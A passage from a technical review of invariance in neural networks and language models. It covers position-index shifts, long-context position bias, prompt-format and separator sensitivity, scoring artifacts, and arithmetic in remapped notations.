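Moskalev and colleagues also tested the networks on images that gradually changed from digits to clothing. They multiplied the digit images by 1 − β and the clothing images by β and added them, so a larger β meant a greater change. The networks trained with augmentation alone quickly lost their invariance, even when β was small. The networks with built-in invariance or the penalty remained consistent under much larger changes.

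Built-in invariance guarantees this result for any image, but the penalty does not, so the result shows that invariance learned in training can extend to an unfamiliar kind of image. This may be partly because the networks with the penalty are less sensitive to all changes. Under the sideways shifts, they kept a larger share of their original accuracy than the networks with augmentation alone, but under rotations they did not.

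The evidence is stronger that learned invariance carries over to new examples of a familiar kind. With augmentation alone, a network with no built-in rotation invariance reached 94.0% accuracy on 50,000 new digit images in different orientations. Tahmasebi and Weber found no changed predictions on new graphs after training with rewritten examples. Moskalev and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which networks learned invariance from data without a special architecture.

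Transfer can also be partial, as between the two notations in Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment. The edge-counting networks have not been tested in a comparable way. All their graphs had ten nodes, so the zero flip rate doesn't show whether their invariance would extend to larger graphs.

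## Pretrained language models under shifted positions and altered prompts

Yudin's baseline failed at positions whose vectors had never been paired with digits during training. This explanation is less plausible for a pretrained language model's failures, because its training text puts ordinary words at every position in its window. The model's output can still depend on where a text begins.

### Adding a constant to every position index

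*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) shifted the position indices of sentences without adding any text. A sentence of n tokens normally has the indices 1 to n, but here it had 1 + k to n + k, so the vector for token i became W[w_i] + P[i + k]. The words, their order and the distances between them stayed the same. This method also avoided the main weakness of Yudin's test, in which filler text could compete for attention.

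Sinha and colleagues tested four model families with learned absolute position embeddings. RoBERTa and BART learn by restoring corrupted text, while GPT-2 and OPT learn by predicting the next token. The first test used BLiMP, a set of pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it assigns lower perplexity to the grammatical sentence. Shifting the position indices sharply reduced accuracy for every family except RoBERTa, and the next-token models did particularly badly. These results come from the most favourable setup they found, in which a special first token keeps its usual index and an end-of-sentence token comes before the sentence.

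With GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity at k = 0. The model's predictions therefore depend on the position index, but this figure is not an error rate, because a shift can raise the perplexity of both sentences in a pair without changing which has the lower perplexity.

They then gave OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters six standard tasks, including science questions and paraphrase detection. On most tasks, accuracy fell when the indices shifted, especially when the prompt contained no worked examples. The effect was erratic, and many prompts worked best at a shift other than zero. Larger models were no more robust, and some results suggested they were more sensitive.

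The last experiment fine-tuned all four model families on three small language tasks at position shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300 and tested each model at all four shifts. Accuracy dropped when the test shift differed from the training shift. Fine-tuning and testing at the same non-zero shift also gave worse results than doing both at zero, so part of the preference for zero must come from pretraining.

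An unfamiliar combination of signals can explain these failures more easily than an untrained position table can. In ordinary text, a token at index 101 has 100 tokens before it, but after a pure shift it has almost none. Haviv and colleagues found that a causal model can work out how many tokens precede each one, so after the shift this count conflicts with the index. Sinha and colleagues suggest a mismatch of this kind, which would explain why RoBERTa, which has no causal restriction, did better. The test therefore isolates the index, but it uses an input that never occurs in normal use.

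These results are now mainly of historical interest, since many later models use rotary encodings. Rotary attention depends on the distances between tokens, and adding k to every index leaves those distances unchanged, so the output can't change except through rounding, whatever the model has learned. Sinha and colleagues exclude relative encodings from their method for this reason. Their preferred setup would be misleading in a rotary model, because it keeps the first token in place while shifting the rest, which changes the distance between the first token and the others.

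### Position effects in long contexts

To test position in a rotary model, researchers have to move the relevant text within a longer input. The best-known result is the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models do best when the relevant information is near the beginning or end of the input and worse when it is in the middle. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews explanations based on attention. Tokens at either end receive more attention than their relevance justifies, and the first few tokens, called *attention sinks*, absorb attention even when they carry little meaning. Relative encodings don't prevent this, because in a causal model every later token can still attend to the first one.

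According to the review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the shape of positional bias changes with the task and the length of the input, and the end has a greater advantage in longer inputs. The bias can also become marginal in practical document search, where distracting passages benefit from the favoured positions too.

Newer models are also less affected. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in five languages, using multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents. Position bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were much more robust, and models that reason at length before answering performed almost equally well wherever the information appeared. The U-shaped curve seen in earlier models therefore does not describe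 the strongest current ones well.

Longer inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when the evidence stays next to the question. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks in inputs of increasing length. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even though they could perfectly retrieve the relevant information. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. A test that moves a question by adding text therefore needs to control for length.

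In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) varied prompt length and format together. He generated facts about 8,780 fictional entities, wrote them as a markdown list, plain text, prose and a table, and asked Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models to recall them. Recall was nearly perfect in every format up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 percentage points between formats. The best format for one model and length was sometimes the worst for another.

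Near their context limits, the models' rates of refusing to answer also rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. This suggests that format matters most when a model is already close to failing. But the other formats used 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text, so part of the difference could come from length. Eliav's paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its figures need replication.

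### Separators, spaces and capital letters

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) contains the most widely cited measurements of format sensitivity in short prompts. Its tool, FormatSpread, generates prompts that differ only in details such as separators, spacing, capitalisation and option numbering, then searches for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy. The difference between those two accuracies is the *spread*.

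Sclar et al. tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, measuring the spread in accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats for each task. With ten formats per task, the median spread across the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. Adding formats can widen the spread but not narrow it, so the GPT-3.5 figures are not directly comparable with the others.

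In one example, a model had to decide whether a passage concerned a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four labels would get about 25% right, so guessing alone can't explain the 4.3%. A model that almost always chose one rare label could score that low. If that happened here, removing the colons changed which labels the model preferred more than how well it understood the passage.

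The effects of format changes were hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in sequence and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three scores were randomly ordered. Formats that helped one model often failed to help another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format 14% of the time.

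In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change. Benchmark prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question, and the researchers varied only the character between examples. They tried 30 characters, including a newline, an exclamation mark and a hash sign. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in per cent on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and on tests of science and common sense. The four open models are instruction-tuned.

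| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7–52.0 | 41.9–47.7 | 22.3–51.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8–60.2 | 59.2–69.7 | 65.0–81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1–65.0 | 47.0–48.8 | 77.6–82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2–80.2 | 67.2–69.8 | 35.0–74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0–78.6 | – | – |

The ranges vary greatly between benchmarks, and some of the widest are due to a few characters. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, but at least 61.0% with each of the other 28 characters. Without those two, its range shrinks from 45.6 points to 17.6. Gemma's range on CommonsenseQA shrinks from 16.4 points to 2.4 without the question mark.

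Separating examples with a question mark gave the lowest score in 6 of the 13 combinations of model and benchmark. The question mark may not be neutral, because it can make the answer in a solved example look doubtful. Naming the separator in the prompt raised average accuracy, in one case from 52.2% to 77.8%, so some errors probably came from unclear boundaries between examples.

In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, changing the separator can reverse the order of Gemma and Qwen, but Llama-3.1-8B can lead the three smaller models only if they don't all use the same separator. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a choice of separator can put any model in the lead.

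Prompt changes also have large effects on some newer models, but not all. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested four prompt formats on 50 calculations about electrical networks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 3.1 times as large in its worst format as in its best, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's error hardly changed. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 36% to 67% on five legal classification tasks with a standard prompt containing solved examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored at least 87% on all five with the same prompt. On one task, GPT-5.4's score rose to 92.9% with a simpler prompt that had no examples. The simpler prompt removed content that could have helped or misled the model, so it changed more than the layout.

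Searching for unusual prompts can produce even larger differences. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write instructions unrelated to the task, about style, ritual or an invented persona. They selected the best instructions on one set of questions and tested them on another. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best general-purpose prompt and 68.0% for prompts optimised for each benchmark.

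The gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is suspicious. The same model scored between 47% and 83% with the general-purpose prompts and 92% with the unrelated ones. The unrelated prompts may have improved its reasoning, but they may also have made it finish its answers or write them in a form the scoring program recognised.

### The case that scoring causes much of the variation

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method, *log-likelihood scoring*, compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers and counts the most probable as the model's choice. Another searches the generated text for an answer in a prescribed form. Either method can score an answer incorrectly when a prompt changes how the model expresses it.

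For example, one of their prompts asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will first write "I". If the scoring compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, the result may differ from the option the model would have chosen at the end of the sentence. Text matching has similar problems. On one of their benchmarks, "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

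Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B, as well as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. As an alternative to the usual scoring, Hua and colleagues gave another language model the question, the correct answer and the tested model's full response, and had it judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

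Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, accuracy averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, so the twelve scores can't be more than about 2.4 points apart. The low of 25% is what guessing among four options would give, which is consistent with the scoring no longer measuring the model's real choice.

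Model rankings also became more stable. The average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended considerably on the template.

Several checks support the new scoring. A second judge model gave similar results on ARC-Challenge, and human annotators mostly agreed with the first judge, though less often on questions about stories. For mathematics, the usual scoring already recognised equivalent expressions and produced results about as stable as the judge's. Improvement in recent models does not fully explain the change, because the new scoring also reduced the standard deviation across reworded prompts for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 points to 1.8.

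*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) provides independent support. It varies the instructions about output format across four instruction-tuned models and seven tasks, with 140,000 generated answers in total. Differences in whether a program could parse the answers explained much of the difference in accuracy.

### Which findings survive

The criticism seriously weakens the evidence from the largest accuracy spreads. Sclar and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring for the open models and matched the start of the generated answer for GPT-3.5. Under answer matching, 24% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least five points, compared with 11% under log-likelihood scoring. Switching to log-likelihood scoring therefore removes more than half of these larger effects, although that method has its own problems. A 76-point spread is good evidence that punctuation can affect a benchmark score,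 but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the model lost the ability to do the task.

The results for separators have the same problem. Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o on its generated text because its probabilities were unavailable, so they appear to have used log-likelihood scoring for the open models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.2% on ARC-Challenge in their tests but 82.6% in Hua and colleagues' tests. The prompts also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap, but Su and colleagues' setup clearly missed much of what the model could do. The standard program for extracting answers failed for GPT-4o, so they had to write another. Without the share of unreadable answers for each separator, we can't tell how much of the 45.6-point range is due to wrong answers.

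The right option in the wrong format can still be a real failure if another program has to use the answer, because it would break that system even though it would satisfy a person. The dispute is partly about whether a benchmark should represent use by programs or by people.

This criticism applies less to the position-index results. Shifting every index leaves the prompt and the possible answers unchanged, so it can't create a mismatch between the answer format the prompt requests and the one the scoring expects. The power-flow results are also harder to dismiss because they come from comparing numerical errors rather than wording, although 50 cases is a small sample.

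The clearest remaining evidence comes from Hua and colleagues themselves. For each benchmark, annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the 300 questions, which they present as evidence of stability. For the other 27%, the answers changed between right and wrong at least once. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

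Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was almost constant, yet 7 of the 50 sampled questions changed between right and wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, 24 of 50 changed. Average accuracy can stay stable despite such changes, as the bounds given earlier imply. The annotations may underestimate how often answers changed, because two different wrong answers count as agreement.

The measured effect of changing the template depends on how many templates are compared. Across the 300 questions, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81. Since each answer is marked right or wrong, this means that switching between two randomly chosen templates changes the correctness of at most about 9% of answers. Across all 12 templates, correctness changes at least once for 27% of questions. Some of these changes have other causes, since the mathematics templates also used different worked examples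 and the annotators often disagreed about the story questions. Neither problem affects the Gemma-2 results on the two science benchmarks.

These models are therefore sensitive to the prompt on individual questions, but their average accuracy varies much less than the older spreads suggest. The failure is also far milder than in Yudin's networks, where accuracy dropped to chance. Training on several formats, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) proposes, might reduce the remaining sensitivity.

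### Unknown training formats

We know which pairs and positions were in the training data for Yudin's networks, but for most pretrained models we don't know which formats or questions were. A benchmark question may have appeared in training, perhaps in the benchmark's standard layout. High accuracy in that layout could then come partly from memory, and a drop in another layout could mean that the model no longer recognises the question. Eliav avoids this problem for content by inventing the facts, but markdown lists and tables are common in ordinary text, so the formats may still have been in the training data.

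We also can't use accuracy to decide which formats were familiar. If we call a format unfamiliar because the model fails on it, the claim that unfamiliar formats cause failures becomes circular. Su and colleagues counted separators in one public fine-tuning dataset, where newlines made up 67% of the characters counted. Newlines worked well in many of their tests, but exclamation marks, which don't appear in that count, gave the best MMLU results for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. Since the dataset belongs to a different model family, we can't tell from this comparison whether familiarity matters.

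A complete record of the training text would help, but counting separators in it would not be enough. We would need to know which kinds of content appeared in which formats, because a model may have seen a layout thousands of times in computer code and never around an exam question. Without that information, a different answer to a reformatted prompt shows that the model is not invariant to the change in format, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to generalise to a new format or learned different behaviour for two familiar ones. Some arithmetic tests use invented notation, which makes it easier to choose a format that training is unlikely to have covered.

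## Large models adding numbers in unfamiliar notation

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced the ten digits with ten letters, so that 1996 + 126 became "dcce + dae" and the correct answer, 2122, became "adaa". This notation is unlikely to have appeared in a model's pretraining data. The numbers and the rules for adding them stay the same, but the notation changes in both the problem and the expected output. The expected output also changes in Shintani's wider layout for small models.

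Their dataset has 100,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. Besides replacing the digits, they swapped the operands and measured how accuracy changes with length. The study's summary mentions 12 leading models, but its appendix lists 38, 30 of them with results in both notations.

### Letters in place of digits

The first version of *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (2025) summarises its results as a fall in accuracy from 73.8–99.8% with digits to 7.5% with letters. The 73.8% is ERNIE-Speed's score, while the 99.8% and the 7.5% are both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The final version gives 7.5% as an upper limit, but several models in its tables scored higher. The table shows some of the final version's figures for whole answers, in per cent.

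| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2 | 27.2 |

If both columns cover the same sums, at least 92% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers must differ between the two notations. Changing a prompt's punctuation typically has a far smaller effect.

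The two prompts differ in more than notation, though. The digit prompt has a short instruction to think step by step and put the answer in a box. The letter prompt has a table of all 55 sums of two letters, instructions for adding column by column, and two worked examples, but it doesn't include which digit each letter stands for.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that such instructions can lower accuracy even with ordinary digits. Yan and colleagues gave some models written rules for addition and worked examples, including the same two sums that the letter prompt writes in letters. A separate language model judged whether the column additions were right. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.4% with the short prompt, 33.2% with rules and examples in digits, and 0.1% with letters. The longer instructions may therefore account for about half of the drop from 71.4% to 0.1%, and the notation for most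 of the rest.

Fine-tuning on one notation did not improve accuracy in the other. Training Qwen2.5-7B on sums in digits raised its accuracy with digits from 83.0% to 97.2%, but its accuracy with letters fell from 0.6% to zero. Training on letters raised accuracy with letters to 30.7% and cut accuracy with digits to zero. Since the model could solve most sums in digits before this training, a score of exactly zero suggests that it had started answering in letters rather than lost the ability to add. The letter-trained model got 96.9% of sums with up to three digits right, but only 1.2% of those with 10 to 12 digits.

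### Swapped operands and longer numbers

Yan and colleagues also looked for pairs in which a model consistently got A + B right but B + A wrong, over ten attempts at each. In the first version of their paper, Llama-3.3-70B had 1,771 such pairs with digits, or about 3.5% if the 100,000 problems form 50,000 pairs. Random sampling is an unlikely explanation because each sum was repeated ten times, so these are real failures of invariance. The same model had only 81 such pairs with letters, but this doesn't show that it was more consistent, because a pair counts only if the model gets one order right, and with letters it rarely got either right.

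Models can learn that order doesn't matter, at least in small experiments. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) trained transformers on modular sums with several terms. Some sums appeared in many orders and others in only one, with the remaining orders kept for testing. They report that the transformers generalised to the unseen orders. They also included an operation whose answers were arbitrary but the same in any order, so that calculation could not help. Other operations did depend on order, so that ignoring order everywhere would fail.

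The length test is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues argue that a system following one rule should be equally accurate at every length or get steadily worse as numbers get longer. They report that accuracy instead falls for numbers of 4 to 6 digits and recovers for 8 to 10. But their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B show no such recovery. Its accuracy falls steadily from 95.1% at four digits to 79.2% at nine, then stays near 79% up to 13 digits. Turning the sums into short word problems had a clearer effect, raising the model's accuracy at nine digits from 79.2% to 93.0%.

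### Symbols that already have a meaning

Models can add less accurately when familiar digits are given new meanings than when letters replace the digits. Yan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with digits whose meanings had been shifted, so that the character 0 might stand for 1. For numbers of up to three digits, accuracy was 85.1% with normal digits, 55.4% with letters and 1.3% with shifted digits. Letters and shifted digits require the same number of replacements, so the amount of translation can't explain the gap between them. The model probably did worse with shifted digits because their usual meanings interfered.

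De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) studied this interference directly in *Semantic Deception*, using five sums with numbers of three to five digits. Each prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a new symbol to each digit, the plus sign and the equals sign. The sums stayed the same while the symbols changed from meaningless strings of letters to unrelated words, then to words that formed a sentence. In the most misleading version, 34825 + 6071 = appeared as "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response was 40896, in digits or in the new symbols.

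The table gives the percentage of correct sums, based on ten attempts at each of the five.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

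GPT-4o always treated the prompt as a sum, even when it got the answer wrong. The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, sometimes answered the question in the sentence instead. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that repeating the misleading words during a long chain of reasoning could make them more influential. That is possible, but o1 still had the best results of the four models.

GPT-4o and R1 have identical scores in four of the five rows, which would be a surprising coincidence, so one of the two columns may contain an error. Each row also has only five sums, so a few awkward sentences could change the scores a lot. Some questions include "answer in one word", which might make a model skip the intermediate steps. That would lower accuracy even if the meaning of the other words had no effect.

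### Where long additions go wrong

A model can also make many mistakes in ordinary notation. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of equal length and "write just the answer". They used 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without access to code fell well below 100% accuracy on longer numbers.

Bie and colleagues found two common kinds of error. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers with their digits out of line. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. They counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched a shifted sum. In a *close carry error*, the first wrong digit is off by one because the model carried from a column that added up to 9 or didn't carry from one that added up to 10.

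Misalignment and close carries together account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while misalignment was more common for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Misalignment seems related to how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 123456 becomes 123 and 456, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. In the longer number, the groups no longer match thousands and millions. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. When GPT-4o and Opus 4.1 misaligned numbers, they most often shifted them by three digits, whereas the Gemini models and Gemma 3 most often shifted them by one. In each case, the shift was the length of one full token. However, the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall.

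Close carries cause more wrong answers in longer sums mainly because longer sums contain more of them. Bie and colleagues found that errors on close carries occur roughly independently, so a model that gets a share p of them wrong gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a model with p = 1% and the same reliability in every column would get about 98% of ten-digit sums right but only 82% of 100-digit sums.

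Misalignment is harder to classify, because adding digits changes both the numbers and how they are split into tokens. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) also notes that length tests check number representation and the addition procedure together. To isolate presentation, researchers have to write the same sum with different token boundaries. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work that did this with GPT-4 and found that separators grouping digits from the right improved accuracy, so at least some of these errors depend on presentation.

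### The translation objection

The main objection to the letter test is that it requires extra work. A person who adds well in digits would also make more mistakes with "dcce + dae", and we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand addition. If a model converts the letters to digits, adds them and converts the result back, it can fail at either conversion.

Even a small error rate per symbol would greatly reduce accuracy on long numbers. Adding two n-digit numbers involves reading 2n symbols and writing about n. If the model handles each one correctly with probability t, translation succeeds with probability t³ⁿ. The table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B with t = 0.92, using the middle of each range for n. The last column is the measured accuracy with digits multiplied by t³ⁿ. All figures are percentages.

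| Number of digits | Digits, measured | Letters, measured | Letters, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.1 | 55.4 | 51.6 |
| 4–6 | 79.0 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| 7–9 | 73.6 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 10–12 | 72.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 13–16 | 68.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 18–20 | 60.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The close fit suggests that the model had a working procedure for letters but made frequent mistakes. An error in about 22% of columns would produce the same pattern, so the fit doesn't show that the mistakes were in translation. The model could also have followed the addition table without converting letters to digits. The data are uncertain too, since another table in the paper gives the same model's accuracy with letters as only 29.1% for 1 to 3 digits and 0.07% for 4 to 6, which doesn't fit the pattern.

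Even if the objection is right, the models lack invariance, because their answers still depend on the notation. But the objection weakens Yan and colleagues' further conclusion that models match patterns instead of using the rules of addition. A model could have learned those rules and still process an invented notation poorly.

The results from De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that reading need not be the main obstacle. When meaningless strings replaced the digits and GPT-4o had a dictionary, it got 94% of sums right. These sums contain eight digits on average, so it handled each digit correctly at least 99% of the time. At that rate, translation would succeed for about 60% of 20-digit sums, yet GPT-4o scored 9.6% on the letter test across all lengths. The letter test provided no dictionary, required answers in letters and had longer instructions, all of which could contribute to the gap.

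In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 calculations in 20 real numeral scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai, and separately asked the models to convert single numbers to ordinary digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted 92% correctly, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, and Llama-3.3-70B 77%. Even at 77%, a model should read both numbers in a calculation correctly about 59% of the time, or more often if its errors are concentrated in a few scripts, as they were here. But average accuracy on the calculations fell by 66% to 87% compared with ordinary digits, which is more than difficulty in reading the numbers can explain.

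The conversion test went in only one direction, so the models may still have had trouble writing the answer. The prompts also didn't ask for step-by-step working, so a model that could convert the numbers when asked may not have done so before calculating. Giving the models a list of matching digits helped more than any other change to the prompt. In a statistical model of the results, which left out Gemini and the hardest scripts, the list multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8. Using Devanagari instead of ordinary digits divided the odds by about 7, so the list recovered only part of the loss.

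A better test would give the same model the same sums in several conditions. One condition would use the long letter prompt with ordinary digits in place of the letters, to measure the effect of the instructions. Others would ask the model only to convert the lettered numbers into digits, or only to convert the answers back into letters. If accuracy with letters roughly equals accuracy with digits multiplied by the accuracy of each conversion, translation errors explain the loss. If it is much lower, the model is failing to use abilities it has.

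Researchers could also train a model to convert the new notation almost perfectly without showing it any sums, and then test it on addition. If the model still failed, that would be strong evidence that its skill at addition is tied to familiar digits. Success would show that it can apply the skill to a new notation once it can read it.

### Reasoning, tools and newer models

Models depend much less on notation when they reason at length before answering, but those tested were still far from invariant. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on long written reasoning. In the letter test, it scored slightly lower than the original with digits, but 27.2% with letters, compared with the original's 4.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons at length, scored 56.0% with letters.

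A model that can run code can avoid doing most of the arithmetic itself. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate when it could calculate sums with short Python programs. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. A short program could also translate letters into digits, but none of these studies tested that combination.

Newer models have replaced all those used in the letter and script tests. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test with remapped digits on a leading model from mid-2026 or later, so we don't know how much of the failure remains.

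In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested newer but mostly small open models on familiar notations: Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. He wrote 3,600 word problems in a standard form and in equivalent forms, using fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or different units. The models got 96.9% to 99.6% of the standard versions right. Mistral Small 4 solved every tested version of 84.8% of the problems, and the other models did so for 93.5% to 98.1%.

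The largest apparent failure was due to a scoring error. GPT-OSS-20B initially scored 1.7% on questions that used scientific notation, because the program that read the answers did not accept forms such as "1.494 x 10^4". The score rose to 98.8% when Atta-Duncan corrected for this.

Mistral Small 4 made real errors with units. For example, when a problem gave lengths in centimetres and asked for metres, it multiplied 11 by 330 correctly but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. It got only 69.9% of the problems with converted units right, and 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. Its reasoning mode was off, and half of its responses to these problems were no longer than 11 tokens. The Qwen models also had reasoning off, but they typically wrote more than 160 tokens and got at least 99.7% right. Mistral's short responses left little room to convert the units first,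 which may explain its errors, though the models also differ in other ways.

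## Training and design changes that produce invariance

Researchers have tried to produce invariance by changing the position labels a network receives, the examples it trains on, or the loss it minimises. Position labels are the easiest of these to change. Yudin's curriculum moved each sum by adding filler text, whereas *SHAPE* leaves the text unchanged and adds a random number k to every position index. *SHAPE* draws a new k between 0 and 500 each time a training example appears, and sets k to 0 after training. The differences between indices stay the same, so the network can use distances but can't depend on any particular index.

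In one of the English–German translation experiments in *SHAPE*, each input was ten neighbouring sentences joined together. The researchers moved the first sentence to the end and scored its translation with BLEU (0 to 100). The score fell from 28.8 to 20.7 with ordinary absolute positions, but only from 28.5 to 27.1 with random offsets. These inputs came from the training data, so unfamiliar sentences can't explain the larger drop. The move also changed the sentence's neighbours, so the 1.4-point loss with random offsets may not be due to its position.

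They also added offsets of 0, 100, 250 and 500 to the same inputs without moving anything. The network trained with random offsets produced almost identical internal vectors in all four cases. But all four offsets lie within the training range, so this doesn't show what happens beyond it.

Random offsets left the score on ordinary translation at 30.5 and hardly changed training speed. Relative encodings gave the same score but ran about 9% slower. When training excluded sentences longer than 50 tokens, random offsets raised the test score from 29.2 to 29.8, about the same as with relative encodings.

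Randomizing the starting index helps a network handle shifts along the input, but it doesn't help the network find matching digits when the distance between them changes. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, used this method as a baseline for ordinary addition. Networks trained this way on numbers of up to 30 digits worked reliably only up to 34 digits, no further than networks without position encoding.

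### Labels for place value

*Position coupling* gives digits with the same place value the same position label. To add 653 and 49, Cho and colleagues write 49 as 049 and the answer as 0702, then reverse the answer to 2070 so that its units digit comes first. The table shows the labels under three schemes, omitting the markers at the start and end of the text.

| Character | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
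|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Random offset, k = 20 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Position coupling | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

To write the first answer digit, the network starts from the equals sign, which has label 9, and must find 3 and 9, which both have label 8. For the next digit, it starts from label 8 and must find 5 and 4, which have label 7. The rule "find the digits whose label is one lower" therefore works in every column, whatever the length of the numbers. This is the column symmetry that Xu and colleagues identified in addition. The starting label (6 in this example) is random during training, so the network is trained to apply the rule with many different labels.

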